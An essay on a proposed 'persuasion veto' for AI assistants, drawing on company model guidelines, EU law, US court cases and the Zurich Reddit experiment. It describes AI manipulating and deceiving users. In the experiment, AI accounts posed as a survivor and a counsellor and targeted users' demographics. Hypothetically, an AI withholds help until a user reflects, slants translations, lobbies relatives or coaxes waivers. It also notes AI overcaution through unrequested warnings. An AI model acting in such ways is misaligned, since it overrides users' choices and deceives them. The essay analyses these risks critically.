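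Both companies rule out manipulation that exploits people's psychological weaknesses. Anthropic adds that Claude has probably gone wrong if it is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, a test the woman's AI would pass. In its constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude to be wary of actively promoting its own views.

The two documents differ more in what a user can switch off. In Anthropic's example, a user who is discussing personal struggles can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help, provided there are no signs of risk. This lets the user refuse one kind of persuasion. OpenAI relies on a general ranking of instructions that lets users override many of the model's defaults by asking, so an instruction such as "don't try to change my mind about this" should work in ordinary use.

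But both companies rank the business that builds a product above the person who uses it. A firm that ran a coaching app could tell the model to keep returning to the user's goals, and a user's request to stop would then conflict with a higher-ranking instruction. Both companies forbid such firms from turning the model against users, and Anthropic explicitly forbids manipulating users against their interests. An honest but persistent coach might not break either rule. Anthropic says that operators, its term for these businesses, can make reasonable product decisions without having to justify them. It also recognizes users' right to make decisions about their own lives, but doesn't add that they can do so without justification.

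In 2025, OpenAI decided that ChatGPT should by default help people think through major personal choices instead of answering outright. The announcement mentioned no setting to turn this off. Users can ask for a direct answer, either in the chat or in ChatGPT's custom instructions, but OpenAI didn't promise that the model would comply on high-stakes personal questions. Even if ChatGPT is right to withhold a verdict, that doesn't explain why users shouldn't be able to turn off the questions it asks instead.

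### Persuasion that nobody knew about

People can't use a right to refuse AI persuasion if they don't know it is happening. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran an undisclosed experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with several million members. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind.

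The researchers used accounts that looked human to post more than 1,700 AI-written comments. In some, the AI claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For one group of posts, a second language model guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts so that the reply could target them. *Can AI Change Your View?*, a draft paper on the experiment, reports that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. The draft was not peer reviewed. Because the AI invented personal experiences, the result also can't show how well honest arguments would have done.

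The forum's members had volunteered to hear persuasive arguments, but from people, under rules that required users to disclose AI-generated comments. A member who would gladly debate a trauma counsellor might have refused to debate a language model presented as one. She could stop replying to the account, but she couldn't refuse it for being an AI because she didn't know that it was.

The researchers told the moderators only after they had finished collecting data. The moderators filed an ethics complaint, asked the university to block publication, and informed the forum's members in April 2025. The university had already formally warned the lead researcher. It at first declined to block publication, saying the project gave important insights and carried little risk. After a public outcry, the researchers decided not to publish, and the university said its ethics committee would review such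 studies more strictly. Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was preparing formal legal demands.

All of these responses came after the persuasion was over. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. Disclosure rules could help earlier. The European Commission explains that Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. This gives people the knowledge they need to refuse persuasion, although it doesn't give them a way to refuse.

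### The parts that no rule supplies

| Rule | Who can use it | What triggers it | What it forbids | Does it stop honest persuasion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Anyone with grounds to complain; authorities enforce it | Manipulative techniques and likely significant harm | Selling or using the system | No |
| EU right to object to marketing | The person whose data a company uses | Her objection, without reasons | Using her data for direct marketing | Yes, for marketing |
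| Freedom of thought | Everyone, mainly against governments | Coercion or other improper influence | Forcing or improperly altering belief | Generally no |
| US postal law in *Rowan* | The householder | Her notice about an advertisement | All further mail from the sender | Yes, for mail from advertisers |
| OpenAI's *Model Spec* | Users, as a matter of company policy | A user's decision or instruction | Pursuing an agenda; overriding a decision after raising a concern | Partly |
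| Anthropic's constitution | Users, as a matter of company policy | A user's decision or request | Manipulation; unrequested moralizing | Partly |

None of these rules gives the woman an enforceable power to stop an AI's honest, non-commercial persuasion. The two legal powers she could use without giving a reason apply to marketing and mail from advertisers. The developers' documents do cover this kind of conversation, but they are instructions to a model. If the model doesn't follow them, she can complain to the company or stop using the model.

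No rule protects her from losing something by refusing, either. American postal law lets her shut out a sender altogether, so it doesn't need to regulate how the sender treats her afterwards. Anthropic forbids Claude to give someone worse help while pretending to do its best. Claude therefore couldn't secretly give her a poor translation, but it could still openly decline to translate. Neither company's document has a rule against making help depend on a session of reflection.

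The immunity is missing too, because a company can rewrite its own document whenever it likes. OpenAI's first *Model Spec*, from May 2024, had a section headed "Don't try to change anyone's mind". In one example, a user says the earth is flat after the model has given the facts, and the preferred reply is that the model isn't there to persuade anyone. OpenAI dropped that section in February 2025. There were fair reasons for this, since a model that never challenges a false belief can mislead people by being agreeable, but users who had liked the old rule had no say in the change. Anthropic's test of what a person would endorse on reflection leaves a different gap, because an AI could use it to discount that person's refusal.

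People have the least protection against silent modelling. European law lets the woman stop a company from profiling her for marketing without giving a reason, but an assistant that estimates what she would want after more thought usually does so for another purpose. Unless she has grounds that the company must accept, the assistant can stop talking to her about the letters and still keep estimating what she would want.

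## How a persuasion veto would work and when it should give way

A company could build a veto into its assistant, giving users the power that current law does not. If the veto were poorly worded, an AI could obey it exactly and still wear someone down. For the woman who wants her grandmother's letters translated, a workable version would have five parts.

| Part | Rule | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
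| Invoking it | Any plain refusal works, typed, spoken or by button. The AI confirms in fixed words and doesn't ask why. | The AI disputes whether she really refused |
| Coverage | The AI stops using facts, questions, arguments and reminders to influence one decision, in all the company's products. | The AI switches from arguments to questions, or from one app to another |
| Duration | The veto lasts until she lifts it. | A refusal turns into a pause |
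| Reopening | Only she can raise the subject again. | The AI asks until it gets a yes |
| What the AI may say | It answers her questions and tells her whatever the task requires. | The assistant becomes too unhelpful for anyone to use the veto |

People seldom refuse clearly. A user who says "No, I still want the translation" could be rejecting the AI's recommendation or declining to discuss it. The AI shouldn't ask which she means, because the question would prolong a discussion she may be trying to end. It should treat an ambiguous refusal as a veto. If that is a mistake, she can restart the conversation with a sentence, but if the AI mistakes a veto for disagreement and keeps arguing, she gets the conversation she was trying to avoid.

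It is harder to define what the veto covers. The postal law in *Rowan* stops all mail from a sender, but the woman wants the AI to keep translating. Her veto should therefore apply to one decision, whether she does the translation herself, and leave the AI free to discuss the letters. The AI can tell her that a dialect word means both "cellar" and "hiding place", which she needs to know to follow the story, but not that she would catch more of these double meanings if she learned the dialect. If a remark could be either a translator's note or an argument for doing the translation herself, the AI should leave it out unless she asks.

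Silent modelling needs its own rule. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), a paper on AI that infers users' motivations from their interactions, recommends explicit consent, user control over what the system collects by default, and openness about how the system's insights shape its output. In the woman's case, the company should show her the AI's estimate of her idealized preferences if she asks. After her veto, the AI should also stop using that estimate to decide how to handle her request.

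American police already work under a rule about who may reopen a subject. According to the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*, *Edwards v. Arizona* (1981) held that once a suspect in custody asks to have a lawyer present, police may not question him further until he has one or starts talking to them again himself. If they restart the questioning and he answers, his answers don't show that he gave up his right to have a lawyer present. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court puts expiration date on 'right to remain silent'*, the rule was a response to "badgering", including cases in which police had woken a suspect in the middle of the night to ask him again.

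The woman isn't in custody, and much less is at stake for her, but the rule has the same practical advantage in her case. A transcript shows who raised a subject, while nobody can easily tell whether a yes was sincere. She reopens the subject if she asks why the AI wanted her to do the work, though the AI may then only answer that question. Asking for the next letter doesn't reopen it.

The veto allows the compromise in which the AI makes one disclosure and then stays silent, as long as the disclosure comes before she refuses. After she refuses, the AI can still tell her about a missing page. It doesn't need special permission to mention the house the family may still own, because she will read about it in the translation.

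### Ways around the veto

The veto is worthless if the AI withholds help until she reflects. A company should ban its assistant from making help conditional on reflection. If the AI would translate the letters after a session, it has to translate them without one, just as quickly and well. It declined only because it thought that, on reflection, she would prefer to do the work herself. It would presumably have agreed if she had reflected and still asked for the translation, so it has to agree now.

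An AI could still decline for a different reason, such as that the letters belong to somebody else. It should say so at once and make clear that talking won't change its answer, so that she can take the letters elsewhere. An auditor could check for abuse by counting how often the AI declines a request and then helps after a session of reflection.

The woman would lose the whole service if she avoided the lessons by closing the window, as the usual reply suggests. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar reply in *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025). A Maryland school board had introduced "LGBTQ+-inclusive" storybooks for young children. At first it told parents when teachers would use the books and let children miss those lessons, but it ended this arrangement within a year, and religious parents sued. The Court held that the option of private school or homeschooling didn't resolve their complaint,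 because the government can't make a public benefit conditional on accepting a burden on religious exercise. The ruling doesn't bind AI companies, and an assistant isn't a public school, but the woman would face the same kind of choice as those parents.

An AI could also extend the reasoning of the deliberation loop and treat her refusal as evidence that she can't decide for herself, which would let it cancel the veto whenever she used it. One test for this is whether the AI would have doubted her capacity if she had agreed with it. If it wouldn't have, it has no grounds to doubt her capacity when she refuses.

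The AI might also shift to forms of persuasion that the veto doesn't cover. It could give her a stiff, literal translation with a note about how warm the original is. If she asked about language courses, it could describe the friendly evening class and leave out the exams, and she couldn't object if she didn't notice the omission. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* includes a warning that language models "may present information in a biased or selective way".

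The AI could also try to persuade the woman through her family, for example by writing to her sister. Forethought's guardian angel could flag an issue to a trusted third party, which might be welcome if someone were about to send money to a fraudster. Here, the same ability would let the AI persuade her indirectly despite her veto. The veto should therefore forbid the AI from recruiting other people to make its case.

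A company could reduce slanted framing by passing her request to a fresh copy of the model, which would receive the letters but not the estimate of her idealized preferences. The copy might still produce the same estimate on its own. Auditors could check for slanted framing by running identical requests with and without a veto and comparing the length, quality and emphasis of the results.

### The letters under a weak veto and a strong one

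Suppose the company offers a weak veto that stops only arguments and ends with the conversation. The woman says, "Please stop trying to talk me into this. I just want the letters translated." The AI replies, "Of course, no more arguments. What would you like to have when the letters are finished?" She says she would like a translation. "Then try the first page," it answers, "and I'll do the rest once I've seen it." The veto has expired by Thursday, when she opens a new conversation to ask about a train and the AI asks whether she has had any more thoughts about her grandmother.

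The AI has obeyed the weak veto throughout. It hasn't argued since she told it to stop, and the veto had already ended by Thursday. But she still has no translation and won't get one unless she does part of the exercise she refused.

With the strong veto in the table and a ban on conditional help, the woman says the same thing and the AI answers, "I won't raise that again unless you do. I'll start with the earliest letter." A few minutes later she has the whole translation, with notes about the missing page and the dialect word. A month later she asks, "Why did you think I should do it myself?" The AI says it was guessing that she would enjoy knowing the letters closely. The veto still holds when she goes back to asking about a recipe.

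If the guess was right, she has missed something she would have treasured, and she may never find out. The strong veto allows that loss. She can still learn the language next year, and the AI will help her if she asks.

### Helpful answers still influence people

Even a strong veto can't remove all of the AI's influence on her. A fluent translation might satisfy her curiosity, or it might make her want to learn the language after all. A ban on anything that could affect her decision would therefore forbid the translation.

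The veto should instead forbid the AI from choosing words to influence that decision. The AI should write what it would write for a user about whom it had no opinion. This is difficult when she asks about something close to the vetoed subject, such as whether her grandmother's dialect is hard to learn. The AI has to answer, and an honest answer will probably make the project more or less attractive.

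*Behavior Latticing* warns that AI systems often phrase their output authoritatively, which hides the subjective judgments in it. To avoid this, the AI could tell her how many sounds and endings the dialect changes, and label as a guess any remark about how rewarding she would find it. It could usually leave the guess out, since she asked about difficulty. Some influence will remain, because a company has to decide for all its users how literal its translations are, and an individual veto can't undo that choice.

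### Refusals that outlast their reasons

A refusal can also outlast the person's reasons for it. The woman might refuse in January, retire in June, and have plenty of free evenings by autumn. It seems odd for a remark made in a busy week to keep the AI silent for years.

The Supreme Court put a time limit on the *Edwards* rule in *Maryland v. Shatzer* (2010). Officers may try again to question a suspect who asked for a lawyer after a break in custody of 14 days or more (Farb, 2010, *The United States Supreme Court's Ruling in Maryland v. Shatzer*). Shatzer was in prison for a different offense when he asked for a lawyer during questioning. He went back to the general prison population, and about two and a half years later another detective questioned him. This time he waived his rights and incriminated himself, and the Court let the prosecution use his statements.

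A similar limit would work badly for an AI. The 14 days begin when custody ends, so the suspect gets some time away from his questioners. Someone who uses an assistant every day gets no such break. If her veto lapsed every 14 days, the AI could ask 26 times a year. In the earlier model, if she had a 10% chance of giving in each time, she would have a 94% chance of giving in within the year.

A better solution is a settings page where she can see all her vetoes and lift any of them. The company could also send a yearly notice that lists them without recommending a change. The notice should use the same wording for every subject, and each veto should stay in force if she ignores it. She should also be able to turn the notice off, because otherwise it becomes a yearly request to reconsider.

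Even an outdated veto does her fairly little harm. If she joins a language class in the autumn, the AI can help with her homework without mentioning that she seems to have changed her mind.

### Talking someone into a waiver

Because the woman can lift her veto, a persuasive AI could try to talk her into lifting it. It might say, "I know you've asked me not to discuss this, but may I tell you just one thing?"

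American law also addresses attempts to get people to waive a right they have already invoked. According to FindLaw's copy of the *Shatzer* ruling, *Edwards* established that if a suspect has asked for a lawyer and then waives that right when the police try to question him again, courts presume the waiver is involuntary. A company could go further and ignore any waiver that its AI had asked for. It would also have to stop asking by other routes, such as a pop-up that offers extra features in exchange for turning the coaching back on.

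*Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) describes a more basic difficulty, which it calls the autonomy trap. People normally use consent to control what others may do to them, but the paper argues that consenting to AI can reduce a person's later autonomy in ways she can't fully appreciate when she agrees. For example, an AI might use data she agreed to share to make predictions that limit her options. Similarly, someone who waives her veto for an evening might give the AI what it needs to persuade her to waive it permanently.

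To limit this, a waiver should cover one subject and end with the conversation. Before the waiver takes effect, the company could show a fixed warning like the more specific one in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention*. For the woman, it might read, "The assistant will try to persuade you to translate the letters yourself." That research concerned political persuasion, so nobody knows how well such a warning would work for personal decisions.

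### Opt-in, opt-out and advance instructions

Even a strong veto protects people only after they use it, so a company must also decide what the AI may do before then. Under opt-in, the AI doesn't offer guided reflection or try to change a user's mind until she asks it to. Under opt-out, it may do both until she tells it to stop. With advance instructions, she decides ahead of time what it may do on each subject.

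Many people dislike the idea of an AI that tries to influence them. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 answers to an existing survey that asked English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries to imagine instructing an AI how to behave, in two to five sentences of their own. Influencing users was the trait that people most often rejected. About 18% opposed it unprompted, and of the 282 answers that mentioned it, 265 were negative and 12 were positive.

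This is weaker support for opt-in than it seems. The researchers put complaints about biased AI in the same category as complaints about AI that pushes its views, so the 18% includes people who mainly wanted neutral answers. Two people coding the same sample of answers agreed only moderately across all the categories. Most respondents didn't mention influence, but nobody had asked them about it, so we can't infer their views from their silence. Some of them wanted the AI to "leave the decision to the human", but an AI can argue at length and still let the human decide.

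Two other findings are more useful for choosing a default. Respondents often distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request, which fits an opt-in rule. But some wanted protection without having to request it. One, for example, asked that the AI encourage people in severe distress to seek help. Someone could reasonably want an AI to warn her without being asked but not to offer her a session on her values.

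Guided reflection and arguments about how people should run their own lives should therefore be opt-in. Brief facts and single statements of concern could be opt-out, because people who never think to ask for them would otherwise miss them. People who would benefit from guided reflection may also never ask for it, but if it were opt-out, people who may be tired or polite would have to refuse it, and the farewell experiments suggest that many of them would keep replying instead. People who opt in still need a veto, because they may want to stop halfway.

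Advance instructions, like the geneticists' opt-out, work best when the company asks for them at the outset. They also help when someone switches on a guardian angel in January and tells it to be quiet in March. Normally the March refusal should win, because by then she knows what the angel is like. But she might have asked it in January to override certain later refusals, for example by questioning any large purchase after midnight, however much she protests. A company could honour this request for a narrow situation she described herself, and let the AI impose a short delay. The AI shouldn't be allowed to argue with her throughout the delay, and she should be able to cancel the instruction the next morning.

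### Rules that a transcript can prove broken

A rule against mentioning a vetoed subject before the user does is easier to check than an instruction to respect people's autonomy and not be pushy. Two reviewers reading the same conversation would probably agree about whether the AI raised the subject first, but they could disagree about whether it was pushy. If the AI breaks the rule, the woman can point to the line where it did, and the company can count how often this happens.

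A checkable rule also seems more likely to work, since the career-reflection agent kept most replies within a length limit but ignored instructions about its manner. But it regularly broke the rule that it ask only one question at a time, so software outside the model should check each reply before the user sees it.

An AI could follow every countable rule and still slant a translation, so auditors would also need the paired comparisons described earlier. Checking also requires a person or program to read private conversations. Software could do most of this reading on the user's own device and send the company only a count of violations.

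### Serious harm to others

A veto should sometimes give way, but the AI shouldn't be the only judge of when. Otherwise the AI can declare an exception whenever it disagrees with a refusal, which is the problem the veto was meant to solve. An exception should permit a specific act, such as a warning, and leave the rest of the veto in force.

Suppose a man is selling a car he knows has failing brakes. He tells his AI to stop urging him to warn the buyer, then asks it to write the advertisement. The AI can still decline and say why, because the veto doesn't oblige it to help him deceive anyone. In many cases of harm to others, refusing to help would be enough, without an exception to the veto.

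The AI should be free to keep trying to change his mind despite his veto if the harm is serious and of a kind the law already forbids, since talking to him is milder than reporting him. Without that limit, the AI could justify ignoring a veto by claiming that the woman's sister would be hurt to see a machine translate the letters, because almost any private choice disappoints somebody.

The developer should publish a list of qualifying harms in advance. The AI could then give one warning, but trained staff would have to confirm that the case was on the list before the AI continued. Independent reviewers should check a sample of these decisions, because a company might stretch its own list.

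### Immediate danger

If someone has just taken two medicines that are dangerous together, or says she is about to kill herself, staff can't review the case in time. The AI has to act before they do, even if she has told it never to discuss her health.

An AI's judgment that someone is in immediate danger will often be wrong. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves immediate danger, and the AI recognizes 95% of these but raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. In 100,000 conversations, it would correctly identify 95 emergencies and raise 999 false alarms, so about 91% of its alarms would be false. If every alarm cancelled the whole veto, most of the people who lost it would not be in immediate danger.

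The exception should therefore allow only a short interruption, in which the AI states the danger and tells the person how to reach help. The AI coach in Forethought's sketch would work this way, detecting a mental health crisis and referring the person to experts because it isn't meant to handle crises itself. A crisis worker or doctor then judges whether the danger is real. Afterwards, reviewers outside the product team should examine the alarms and have the authority to narrow what triggers them. Even well-meant warnings can offend people. One respondent in the survey analysed by Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale called an AI's warnings and refusals "concerntrolling".

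### Lack of decision-making capacity

Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. Someone with moderate dementia may lack the capacity to sell her house but still have the capacity to choose how to read her grandmother's letters. A diagnosis alone is therefore not enough to cancel her vetoes.

A clinician or court should decide whether she has capacity, after assessing her for the decision in question. An AI sees mostly text, and it may have given the advice she just rejected. If it notices something worrying that doesn't depend on her refusal, such as her asking the same question six times in an hour, it could tell a person she named in an advance instruction. It shouldn't resume trying to persuade her in the meantime.

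A finding of incapacity is also a poor reason to try harder to persuade her. If she can't weigh arguments, more arguments won't help her make the decision herself, and they may distress her. The power to lift the veto should instead pass to her legal representative, who could then decide with the AI's advice, but the AI would still leave her alone.

### Children and *Wisconsin v. Yoder*

A nine-year-old can't have an unlimited veto. If she could silence a maths tutor whenever it asked her to try again, she might never learn long division. Parents and schools have to decide most of what a young child hears, including from an AI. A community might also want to refuse AI persuasion on its children's behalf.

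Teaching American History's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* excerpts a 1972 Supreme Court decision on a similar question. Wisconsin required children to attend school until age 16. Three Amish fathers kept their children, aged 14 and 15, at home after the eighth grade, and the state fined each father $5. The fathers said high school would expose their children to worldly values at the age when they were learning Amish work and preparing for adult baptism.

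The Court ruled for the fathers, six to one. Wisconsin argued that children who later left the community would be badly prepared for life outside it. The majority called this speculative and noted that the Amish supported themselves and obeyed the law. It found that one or two more years of school would do little to advance the state's aims, and that compulsory attendance seriously threatened the Amish religion.

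The reasoning suits a community that wants its children to grow up without an AI questioning its way of life. An AI that talks to each child every day could exert at least as much pressure to conform as a high school. But *Yoder* is a poor basis for a general veto. A persuasion veto requires no reason, while the Court said that a way of life based on secular considerations wouldn't qualify. Its example was Henry David Thoreau, whose withdrawal to Walden Pond was "philosophical and personal". The woman with the letters wouldn't qualify either. The Amish children had also completed eight years of school, so the decision doesn't support keeping children from all outside teaching.

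Parents later fared better in *Mahmoud*, where the Supreme Court of the United States held, with three justices dissenting, that *Yoder* applies well beyond the Amish. The Court required the school board to notify the parents and excuse their children while the case continued. In both cases religious parents were resisting the government, so neither ruling settles what a parent can demand of a private company. The rulings would be more relevant if a state school required pupils to use an AI tutor that discussed values.

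The main objection to letting a community refuse is that its children may disagree. Justice Douglas, dissenting in part in *Yoder*, wrote that the child's future was at stake, not the parents'. He thought that a child mature enough to have conflicting wishes should have a say before a court exempted her parents. Foster (2009), in *Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972)*, records that three colleagues explicitly disagreed with him. Morgan (1986), in *Wisconsin v. Yoder 406 U.S. 205 (1972)*, reports that Justice Stewart saw no evidence in the record that these children's beliefs differed from their parents'. Justice White, writing separately, pointed out that many Amish children left as adults and had to make their way in the wider world.

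The strong veto is a way to respect both sides, because it stops an AI from raising a subject but still lets people ask about it. Parents, or a community acting with their agreement, could forbid an AI to start conversations about religion with their children. But if a 15-year-old asks the AI whether other people live differently, it should answer her. A parental veto that also blocked her questions would limit what she could find out, and would need a much stronger justification.

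Neither the AI nor the parents should decide alone whether a child is mature enough to ask for herself. The law could set an age at which her choices begin to count, as it does for many other purposes. If a dispute arises before she reaches that age, a court or an independent adviser could ask for her views in private, which is close to what Douglas wanted. Parents would still control what the AI volunteers to a six-year-old.

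### Decisions that belong to a group

Suppose a town council is deciding whether to build a flood barrier and asks an AI to present the case for it. One councillor has told the AI never to try to change her mind about the barrier. If her veto stopped the AI from presenting the case to anyone on the council, she would be deciding what her colleagues could hear.

A personal veto should therefore stop the AI from messaging her privately, but not from reporting to the meeting. As a councillor, she also has a duty to consider the evidence, because the decision affects other people. She can do this without talking to the AI, by reading the report or asking an engineer. If the woman and her sister had inherited the letters together, the sister could likewise ask the AI for its opinion and repeat it to her over dinner.

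Before the debate starts, the group should decide by its usual procedure whether an AI may argue, for which side, and for how long. If the AI or the company behind it made that choice, it could influence a decision that nobody had elected it to make.

The group's permission shouldn't let an AI lobby members one at a time. A single conversation with an AI can be persuasive, so an AI that spoke privately to every councillor might change the vote without anyone hearing the whole case. In the meeting, the councillors all hear the same argument and can answer it in front of one another.
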